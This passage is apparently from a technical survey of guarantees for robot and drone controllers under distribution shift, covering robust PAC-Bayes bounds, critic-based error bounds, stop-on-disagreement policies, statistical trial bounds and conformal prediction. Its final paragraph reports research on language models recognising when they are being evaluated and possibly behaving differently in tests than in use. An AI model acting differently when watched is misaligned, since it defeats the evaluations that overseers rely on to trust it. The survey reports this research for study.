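More source data cannot eliminate the difference between the last two rows. Even if the source failure rate were known exactly, at about 0.055, the formula would give a bound of 0.172, whereas an ordinary bound from 5,000 target environments was 0.110.

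B does not depend on the policy. Suppose two controllers both fail in 5% of source environments, but one usually passes obstacles with 1 cm to spare and the other with 50 cm. Wider obstacles would make the first collide much more often, yet both get the same robust bound. For costs of 0 or 1, the robust training objective is an increasing function of the ordinary one, so robust training selects the same distribution over policies as ordinary training and changes only the certificate.

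A few cylinders with a radius of 1.2 m in the target would also make the KL divergence, and so the bound, infinite.

### A penalty that depends on the controller

Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, replace the KL limit with a Wasserstein limit, which makes the penalty depend on how sensitive each controller is. Let z be whatever varies between runs, such as a sequence of disturbances, and let ℓ(π, z) be the loss of policy π in that run. The *distributionally robust risk* is the worst expected loss over all targets within a radius ρ of the source:

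R_ρ(π) = sup E_T[ℓ(π, z)], over all T with W₁(S, T) ≤ ρ.

Their Theorem 2 bounds its average over the posterior in two steps. The first step handles the shift for a fixed policy. If the loss changes by at most L(π) per unit of change in z, then by Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality no target within the radius can raise the expected loss by more than ρ·L(π). Averaging over the posterior Q gives

E_Q[R_ρ(π)] ≤ E_Q[ε_S(π)] + ρ·E_Q[L(π)].

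The second step replaces the unknown source loss by the training loss. Here the loss need not be bounded, but it must be *sub-Gaussian*, which means roughly that large deviations from its mean are no more likely than for a Gaussian with standard deviation σ(π). An existing PAC-Bayes theorem for such losses states that, with probability at least 1−δ, for every Q,

E_Q[ε_S(π)] ≤ E_Q[ε̂_S(π)] + √( 2·E_Q[σ(π)²]·( KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) ) / (n−1) ).

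Substituting this into the first inequality gives the theorem:

E_Q[R_ρ(π)] ≤ E_Q[ε̂_S(π)] + ρ·E_Q[L(π)] + √( 2·E_Q[σ(π)²]·( KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) ) / (n−1) ).

Only the second step depends on which sample was drawn. If that step holds, the bound covers all targets within the radius simultaneously, including a worst-case target chosen after training. The penalty ρ·E_Q[L(π)] does not shrink as n grows, but training can reduce it by selecting less sensitive controllers.

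For a linear system with a linear controller, both L and σ have explicit formulas. The states and actions of a run are then a linear function of the start state and the disturbances. Stack these inputs into one vector w, and let M be the matrix that turns w into the states and actions, weighted by their importance. If the loss is the length ‖Mw‖, then

| ‖Mw‖ − ‖Mw′‖ | ≤ ‖M(w − w′)‖ ≤ ‖M‖ · ‖w − w′‖,

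so L is the spectral norm ‖M‖. If the disturbances are Gaussian with covariance Σ, σ is ‖MΣ^(1/2)‖. If w never exceeds a length R, σ is ‖M‖·R/2. A controller that damps disturbances lowers both the shift penalty and the sampling term.

Unlike the constants ν and Γ in earlier bounds, ‖M‖ depends on the direction of feedback. In the earlier system s′ = s + 0.1a, now with a disturbance added at each step, the policies a = −s and a = +s both have ν = 1.1. If the loss is the length of the vector of states from step 0 to step 50, ‖M‖ is below 10 for the first policy, which damps deviations, and above 280 for the second, which amplifies them. At ρ = 0.08, the penalty is less than 0.8 for the first and more than 22 for the second.

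### The double-integrator test

Herceg and Antunes tested the theorem on a double integrator, a standard model of an object whose velocity the controller can change. At each step, the position changes by 0.1 times the velocity, and the action adds directly to the velocity. A run lasts 10 steps, so w has 22 entries, two for the start state and two for each step. In training, each entry was Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. The confidence level was 95% and the radius was 0.08.

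The test shifted the mean of the disturbances while staying within the radius. A shift of length 0.08 uses up the whole radius, and is large compared with the length of a typical w from the training distribution, which is about 0.094.

At every sample size tested, the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound (ρ = 0) was below the measured target cost and the robust bound was above it. The robust controllers also had a lower cost on the shifted disturbances than the ordinary ones. A penalty that is the same for every controller could not have produced this improvement by itself.

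In this test σ is 0.02·‖M‖ and the shift penalty is 0.08·‖M‖, or four times σ. With 1,000 disturbance sequences and an illustrative KL divergence of 50, the sampling term would be about 0.35σ. Most of the safety margin would then come from the assumed radius rather than from the data.

The radius ρ is the weakest part of the guarantee. The theorem takes ρ as given, and the test shift was chosen to lie within it, so the experiment could not show what happens when an engineer sets ρ too low. Recordings of real disturbances would improve the estimate of ρ only slowly, because the error in estimating the Wasserstein distance shrinks as n^(−1/d), which is still 0.66 for 10,000 recordings in 22 dimensions.

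The system matrices must also be known and must be the same in training and in use. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a heavier drone, which has different matrices, and Herceg and Antunes leave model uncertainty to future work. The theorem also excludes the usual quadratic cost, because the square of a Gaussian variable has heavier tails than it allows. Only the KL version applies to crash costs, which have no finite L.

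### What neural controllers would need

The two-step proof does not use linearity, so it would hold for neural controllers if L(π) and σ(π) were available for every network that the posterior can produce. With Gaussian disturbances, a value for L is enough, because a Lipschitz function of a Gaussian vector is sub-Gaussian. A bound on how much a change in the disturbances can change the loss through the whole closed loop is therefore still missing. This bound must also be fast enough to compute for many networks during training.

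The recursion with ν from the analysis of changed dynamics gives such a bound for any Lipschitz network in a smooth system. However, at ν = 1.1 this bound allows a change in the first disturbance to grow 117-fold over 50 steps, so the penalty would usually be vacuous.

Stability for every weight is not enough either, because a stable network may still change its action almost suddenly when the disturbances change slightly, as long as the effect dies out later. In *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses*, Galimberti, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2024) note that stability is usually the only property of the network that the closed loop inherits. They show that if the controller can measure or reconstruct the disturbances one step later, the closed loop can also inherit stronger properties, including exponential stability and incremental stability, which limits how far apart two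 runs with different disturbances can drift. The controllers for the two robots reconstruct the disturbances, so they are natural candidates for an extension.

Galimberti and colleagues also cite earlier work on neural controllers whose closed loops are Lipschitz and contracting, meaning that two runs with the same disturbances but different initial states converge. If the only upper limit on L were one shared by all networks in the class, the penalty would again be the same for every controller. To keep the advantage of the linear theorem, training would have to compute or adjust L for each network. Reconstructing the disturbances also relies on an accurate model, although the same paper gives sufficient conditions for stability when the model is somewhat wrong.

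### Good on average, or good in each environment

All these guarantees concern the average over environments. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, prove that no number of training environments can guarantee a robot nearly the best possible performance in each new environment unless it can interact with that environment first.

Their example has m environments, a single state and a single step. In environment i, action i earns 1 and every other action earns nothing, so the best policy for each environment earns 1. Let p_i be the probability of meeting environment i, and q_i the probability that the deployed policy takes action i. The policy's average reward is

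Σ_i p_i·q_i ≤ max_i p_i,

so it falls short of the best policy for each environment by at least 1 − max_i p_i on average. If all environments are equally likely, the shortfall is at least (m−1)/m. This holds even if the source and target distributions are identical and the engineer knows them exactly. If half of all drones leave the factory with swapped wires, for instance, no fixed steering rule can be right more than half the time in the first step.

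Training can achieve an average reward close to that of the best single policy. Ye and colleagues give an algorithm that gets within α of this best average, where a whole run earns at most 1. It needs on the order of ln(N)/α² training environments, where N is the number of policies needed to approximate every policy in the class. For smooth policies with d parameters, ln(N) is roughly proportional to d, so 1,000 parameters and α = 0.1 require on the order of 100,000 environments. For the drones with swapped wires, the best average is ½, so the theorem guarantees only an average reward close to ½.

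A robot that can interact with the target can try a policy and replace it if it does badly. Ye and colleagues propose a method in which training collects a small set of policies that includes a good one for nearly every environment. In the target, the robot tries them in turn and discards those that earn less than expected. If ten environments account for nearly all the probability, the total reward lost over 10,000 runs is of order √(10 × 10,000), or about 316, ignoring logarithmic factors. Without prior training, the standard bound for a problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions is at least 10,000, which is the most the robot could lose.

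A matching lower bound shows that, in the worst case over distributions, no amount of prior training can improve much on this square-root growth. The benefit of training also shrinks over a long deployment, because experience in the target accumulates while the knowledge from training stays fixed. For a class of slot-machine problems, Ye and colleagues prove that over a long enough deployment, even exact knowledge of the distribution of environments cannot reduce the total loss by more than a factor of 16.

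## Computing the bounds and testing policies on target data

To get a guarantee for a particular policy, an engineer needs a value for every term in the bound. Before deployment, the engineer usually has the trained network, a simulator or a log, and perhaps some states from the target environment that aren't labelled with correct actions or rewards.

| Term | What computing it requires | Usual result before deployment |
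|---|---|---|
| Source error | Fresh source runs | A reliable upper limit |
| Discrepancy, simple class | Unlabelled states from both distributions | An estimate with a known margin |
| Discrepancy, neural networks | The same states and a search over pairs of networks | A lower estimate |
| Joint error | Correct actions on the target | An assumption |
| Lipschitz constant of the network | The network's weights | An upper limit, often far too high |
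| Lipschitz constant of the value function | The target dynamics | An assumption |
| Concentrability | Every distribution that a policy can reach on the target | An assumption |
| Shift radius | A large sample from the target | An assumption |

Even the second row is less straightforward for a policy than for a classifier. Someone could carry the drone's camera around the courtyard and record thousands of images, but the camera would record different images when the drone's own policy was flying it. A log's concentrability also can't be determined from the log alone, because the largest density ratios belong to states that are rare or missing in the log.

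A network's weights determine its Lipschitz constant, but computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, as *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) notes. Even approximating it to within any fixed factor is NP-hard for three-layer ReLU networks, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025). Optimisation methods give provable upper limits that are safe to use in a bound, but no fast method can guarantee a limit close to the true value for every network.

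### Searching for the worst pair of networks

The discrepancy has a closed form for linear functions under squared loss, but not for neural networks. Engineers instead use gradient descent to look for two networks whose rate of disagreement differs greatly between source and target. The discrepancy is at least as large as the difference for any pair they find, but another pair may have a larger difference.

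For the rounding sensor and networks with 1,000 units, the discrepancy is 1. A search that found two networks disagreeing near only 300 of the 1,000 midpoints would give 0.3, and a bound computed from that value could be false. More data would not help, because the error comes from the search.

For some networks there is a way to avoid the search. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, approximate the networks by functions that are linear in a suitable set of features. They then compare the second-moment matrices of these features on source and target, much as in the closed form for linear functions. Their algorithm either rejects the target data or returns a function f whose root-mean-square error r satisfies, with probability at least 1−δ,

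r_T(f) ≤ (lowest source error in the class) + λ + α,

where λ is the joint error and α is a chosen tolerance. If the source and target states have the same distribution, the algorithm must accept with probability at least 1−δ. For bounded data that meet a further condition on their tails, it runs in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units. For deeper networks with general Lipschitz units, the time can grow exponentially in 1/α.

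The algorithm can accept the data even when λ is large. The drone with swapped wires meets the same states as the simulated one, so the algorithm would accept, but λ would be large enough to make the guarantee vacuous. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), which introduced this accept-or-reject model, treats a small λ as a realistic assumption.

### A bound for one trained classifier

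An engineer needs a bound for one trained network, not for every network in the class. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use this to replace the maximum over pairs with something easier to find. For a trained classifier f and any other classifier h, they define the *disagreement discrepancy*

Δ(f, h) = ε_T(f, h) − ε_S(f, h),

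which is how much more often f and h disagree on the target than on the source. Let y be the correct response, and suppose it is the same function on both distributions. Then

ε_T(f) = ε_S(f) + Δ(f, y)

by definition. The last term is unknown because y is unknown on the target. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a *critic* h to agree with f on source data and disagree with it on target data, which requires no target labels. If Δ(f, y) ≤ Δ(f, h), then with probability at least 1−δ,

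ε_T(f) ≤ ε̂_S(f) + Δ̂(f, h) + √( (n_S + 4n_T)·ln(1/δ) / (2·n_S·n_T) ),

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of held-out source and target examples. With 10,000 of each and δ = 0.01, the last term is 0.034. With only 68 target examples, the size of the smallest test sets, it is 0.19.

An imperfect search does less harm here, since the critic only has to be worse for f than the correct response is, not the worst function in its class. This is plausible because training optimises the critic to make f fail, while the correct response wasn't chosen for that purpose.

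The bound is only "almost" provable because no one can confirm the condition Δ(f, y) ≤ Δ(f, h) from unlabelled data. Apart from sampling terms, the condition is equivalent to the bound. Rosenfeld and Garg could check it only afterwards, using target labels. Among ordinary classifiers tested on at least 500 target images, they confirmed it with near certainty for 55.7% of the shifts with one type of critic and 25.7% with another. The check was inconclusive for the remaining shifts, and they never found statistical evidence that the condition was false.

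The critics were linear functions either of the network's last hidden features or of its *logits*, the scores it gives to each class. A critic on the logits has less freedom to disagree, which makes the bound tighter but the condition more likely to fail. To train the critics, Rosenfeld and Garg designed a loss that is convex in the critic's scores and never smaller than the 0–1 loss it replaces. Critics trained with this loss reached larger discrepancies on average than those trained with two earlier losses.

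The bound was tested on 11 image datasets. Nine contain images of everyday objects, with shifts such as added frost or fog, a change from photographs to sketches or from synthetic to real images, and new subtypes of each category. The other two contain satellite images from later years and tissue samples from new hospitals. The table lists how often the true error stayed within the predicted limit and the average difference between predicted and true accuracy.

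| Method | Ordinary features: bound held | Average difference | Domain-adversarial features: bound held | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 100% | 0.28 | 100% | 0.19 |
| Critic on logits | 98.9% | 0.15 | 75.0% | 0.09 |
| Critic on logits, without the sampling term | 75.6% | 0.08 | 41.7% | 0.06 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 30.0% | 0.07 | 18.3% | 0.08 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 25.6% | 0.07 | 18.3% | 0.08 |

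The last two rows are earlier methods that estimate accuracy from the classifier's confidence and are not meant to give a bound. With ordinary features, the bound from logits failed in about one in 90 cases, close to the 1% that δ = 0.01 allows, and missed by only a tenth of a percentage point. It remained informative even when accuracy fell by 70 percentage points.

An average difference of 0.15 is still large, since a classifier with a true accuracy of 85% would typically get a guarantee of about 70%. Subtracting a fixed amount from an older method's estimates can also make it more cautious. When Rosenfeld and Garg tuned this amount on the other datasets, average thresholded confidence reached 94.4% coverage with the same average difference of 0.15. However, where it failed, it overestimated accuracy by almost nine percentage points on average.

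The bound is less reliable for domain-adversarial features, which are trained to make source and target hard to tell apart. This training limits how much any critic can disagree with f on the target while agreeing with it on the source, so it can lower the measured discrepancy without lowering the error, as in the earlier examples of aligned features. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this failure from the condition.

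*ODD*, a follow-up by Mishra and Liu (2025), tightens the bound by giving less weight to target images that resemble source images, because the original method trains the critic both to agree and to disagree with f in that region. With ordinary features and logits, the average difference fell from 0.15 to 0.12, but coverage fell from 98.9% to 93.4%, a failure rate well above the 1% that δ = 0.01 allows. Mishra and Liu suspect that their method sometimes overestimates the overlap between the two distributions. They also restore the joint error λ to the theorem for cases where the correct response changes.

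Both papers cover only classifiers. To apply their results to a policy, an engineer would have to collect target states by running that policy, then multiply the resulting error rate per step by a factor for how much harm mistakes do. An engineer who can collect these runs can also estimate the policy's failure rate directly by counting the runs that fail.

### Policies that stop when alternatives disagree

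Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, apply the same idea of competing explanations to policies that act over many steps. They assume that the learner has m expert demonstrations with actions from the source environment, and n recordings, without actions, of the states the same expert visits in the target environment. The dynamics of the two environments may differ in any way.

For deterministic policies, the method selects one policy that fits all the demonstrations, along with a small set of other policies, called *validators*, that also fit them. The robot follows the selected policy while all validators agree with it, and stops or hands control to the expert at the first disagreement. The robot can still act wrongly if the expert would have disagreed with the selected policy before any validator did.

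A few validators are enough because of symmetry. If K + 1 policies are drawn independently from the same distribution, the chance that a particular one disagrees strictly before all the others is at most 1/(K+1). A minimax argument extends this to every policy that fits the demonstrations, including the unknown expert. The number of validators needed therefore depends on the tolerated error but not on the horizon or the size of the policy class.

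For a finite class F that contains the expert, and m = n, the stopping rate on the source is at most

6·√( 6k·ln|F| / n ), with k = log₂(5/δ) rounded up.

The same expression bounds the extra cost on the target before stopping, as a share of the largest possible cost. For 1,000 policies and δ = 0.05, the bound exceeds 1 with 10,000 runs of each kind and falls to 0.1 only with about a million of each.

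This guarantee holds however large the shift is, because it allows the robot to stop. After a large shift, the robot may stop in nearly every run. To bound the stopping rate on the target, Goel and colleagues have to add the total variation distance between the expert's state sequences in the two environments to the bound, so this second bound does depend on the shift.

The experiments used only 30 demonstrations and a practical approximation that the theorem does not cover. When the policy stopped, the expert took over. The table shows what share of the performance difference between the expert and the unassisted policy these handovers recovered.

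| Task | Change on the target | Share recovered | Source runs with a handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% more mass | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

The carefully chosen validators clearly did better than a random selection only on the pendulum. On the other tasks, a random selection and a simple vote among many policies did about as well. The validators' ability to disagree in target states mattered more than how they were chosen. On the walker, validators trained to disagree in those states recovered 51%, compared with 16% for ordinary copies of the policy trained on resampled demonstrations.

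The method recovered nothing when the walker was shoved once at the start of a run, because the later states looked like those in the demonstrations. It also requires an expert who has already operated in the target environment, which may be impossible before deployment.

### Direct trials on the target

If an engineer can run the finished policy on the target, the bound becomes much simpler. The one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

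ε_T(π) ≤ ε̂_T(π) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With 100 independent trials and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.12. The bound has no terms for distance, network capacity, Lipschitz constant or joint error, because the trials come from the target distribution. If the engineer tests ten policies in 100 trials each and deploys the best, the margin rises to 0.16.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the Clopper–Pearson bound is tighter than the one from Hoeffding's inequality. It is the highest failure rate at which the probability of seeing no more failures than were observed is at least δ. With 5 failures in 100 trials, it is 10.2%, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives 17.2%. With no failures in n trials, it simplifies to 1 − δ^(1/n). All 24 outdoor drone flights at 3 m/s succeeded, so the bound would be 11.7% if the flights had been independent draws.

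*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) uses a still tighter bound, which adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. The bound then holds with exactly the chosen confidence rather than at least that much, so it needs fewer trials. For continuous scores, the paper bounds the whole distribution instead of only its average. With 100 trials, a standard result of this type guarantees that, for all scores at once, the true share of runs below a score is at most the observed share plus 0.12.

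All these bounds require independent trials under the same conditions. Vincent and colleagues warn against continuing to test until enough runs have succeeded, and against testing while the light changes at sunset. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that sharing a set-up or operator can also make trials correlated. Comparing two policies takes more trials than certifying one. According to the survey, distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy, although a test that can stop early may need up to a third fewer.

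Simulation can replace some of these trials without any assumption about its accuracy. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run n real trials and recreate each one in a simulator. They also run N further simulations of environments from the same distribution. If Y_i is a real score and Z_i the simulated score for the same environment, the simplest version of their estimate is

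(1/n)·Σ (Y_i − Z_i) + (1/N)·Σ Z_i,

where the first sum runs over the pairs and the second over the additional simulations. The first average directly estimates the shift gap, which the other bounds in the field can only limit from above. Even if the simulator is badly wrong, the estimate is correct on average, but its confidence interval gets wider.

The team tested two policies on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen objects, with 60 paired trials for each policy. For the first policy, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved over a quarter of the real trials. For the second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and simulation saved over a fifth of the real trials. On an easier set of starting positions, the correlation was about zero and simulation saved no real trials. More simulations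 cannot narrow the interval beyond a certain point, because the error in the estimated shift gap depends on the number of real trials.

Another approach is to test the policy in a simulator with artificial disturbances. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for buyers who can query a vendor's policy but not inspect it. The method adds noise to the sensors and commands at many levels and computes a Clopper–Pearson bound for each. A run counts as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget, so a policy can't appear safe by ending every run early. The resulting map of acceptable noise levels covers only the kinds of disturbance simulated. The confidence level also applies to each bound separately, so at 95% confidence an average of up to five bounds in a map of 100 could be false.

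### Conformal prediction under shift

*Conformal prediction* uses past errors to bound the next one with a chosen probability. Suppose a drone predicts a pedestrian's path, and we record its largest prediction error in each of 99 calibration runs. If the next run comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. The probability that it exceeds the 95th smallest calibration error is therefore at most 5%. A planner that stays farther than that error from the predicted path avoids the pedestrian with probability at least 95%, provided such a plan exists.

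After a shift, the rank is no longer uniform. The probability of exceeding the limit can rise from 5% to 15% if the total variation between old and new runs is at most 0.1, or if the density ratio is at most 3. Conformal methods make few assumptions about the predictor, but they need the same information about the shift as the other bounds.

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman and Deshmukh, 2026) uses a generative model to produce data for the new environment and widens the conformal limit to allow for that model's errors. Its plans remained safe under several shifts in a simulator. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that density ratios are hard to estimate in high dimensions and that estimation errors void the guarantee. Its method starts from a policy known to be safe and limits the density ratio between that policy and a new one. The engineer can choose this ratio because both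 policies are known, but it does not describe a change in the environment.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) also addresses shifts caused by policy updates. It calculates the worst shift an update can cause and ensures that the safety guarantee still holds after that shift. Adaptive methods, which widen the limit after each error, can follow arbitrary changes, but according to the same paper they generally do not give a probabilistic guarantee for control.

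The most direct solution is to calibrate on target data. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) studies a controller that switches to a backup near danger. Switching changes which states the system visits, so the method tests the finished controller, including its backup, over whole runs from the deployment distribution. Like the Clopper–Pearson bound, the resulting certificate is based on the number of failed runs.

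### Rare failures

Suppose a policy completes 3,000 independent source runs without a failure. With 95% confidence, its source failure rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.1%. If no environment is more than 50 times likelier on the target than on the source, then

ε_T(π) ≤ 50 × 0.1% = 5%.

If no finite ratio exists, we can conclude nothing about the target from the 3,000 runs. For example, the simulator may contain no strong gusts, and every strong gust in reality may crash the drone.

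The ratio must cover everything that affects the run. If the environments differ in their dynamics, small ratios at each step multiply. With a ratio of at most 1.1 per step, the ratio for a 50-step run can reach 117, which raises the limit to about 12%.

Bounds that add a distance are even less suitable for rare failures. A total variation of 0.01 raises the limit from 0.1% on the source to 1.1% on the target. The KL version of the robust PAC-Bayes bound gives 1.2% for a KL limit of 0.01. To certify a target failure rate near 0.1% using total variation, an engineer would need to know that the distributions differ by much less than 0.001, and estimating such a small distance would take a very large sample.

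Direct trials don't have this problem, but the number needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate being certified. Certifying a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 target runs without a failure, and certifying one below one in a million takes about 3 million.

A bound on average cost does little to rule out disasters. If an ordinary run costs almost nothing and an injury costs 1,000, a guaranteed average cost of 0.05 still allows one injury in every 20,000 runs. This guarantee would also be hard to get from data, because Hoeffding's margin is proportional to the range of the cost. With 3,000 runs and costs up to 1,000, the margin is 22. Capping the cost at 1 reduces the margin to 0.022, but an injury then counts no more than a failed landing. Bounding the whole distribution of scores doesn't help either, because its margin on each probability is also 0.022, which is far larger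 than the probability of a disaster.

### Changes after the test

A certificate from target trials covers only the conditions in which the trials took place. After deployment, motors wear out, seasons change and software updates alter the policy. People may also respond to the robot, for instance by walking closer to a drone once they learn that it avoids them. The tested distribution then becomes the new source distribution, and the engineer again needs either a bound on the shift gap or new trials.

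A policy may also behave differently in trials than in use if it recognises that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could use the internal activations of each of the six language models to tell evaluation prompts from deployment prompts better than chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. However, a model that recognises a test does not necessarily act on it, and *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites evidence that models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested.
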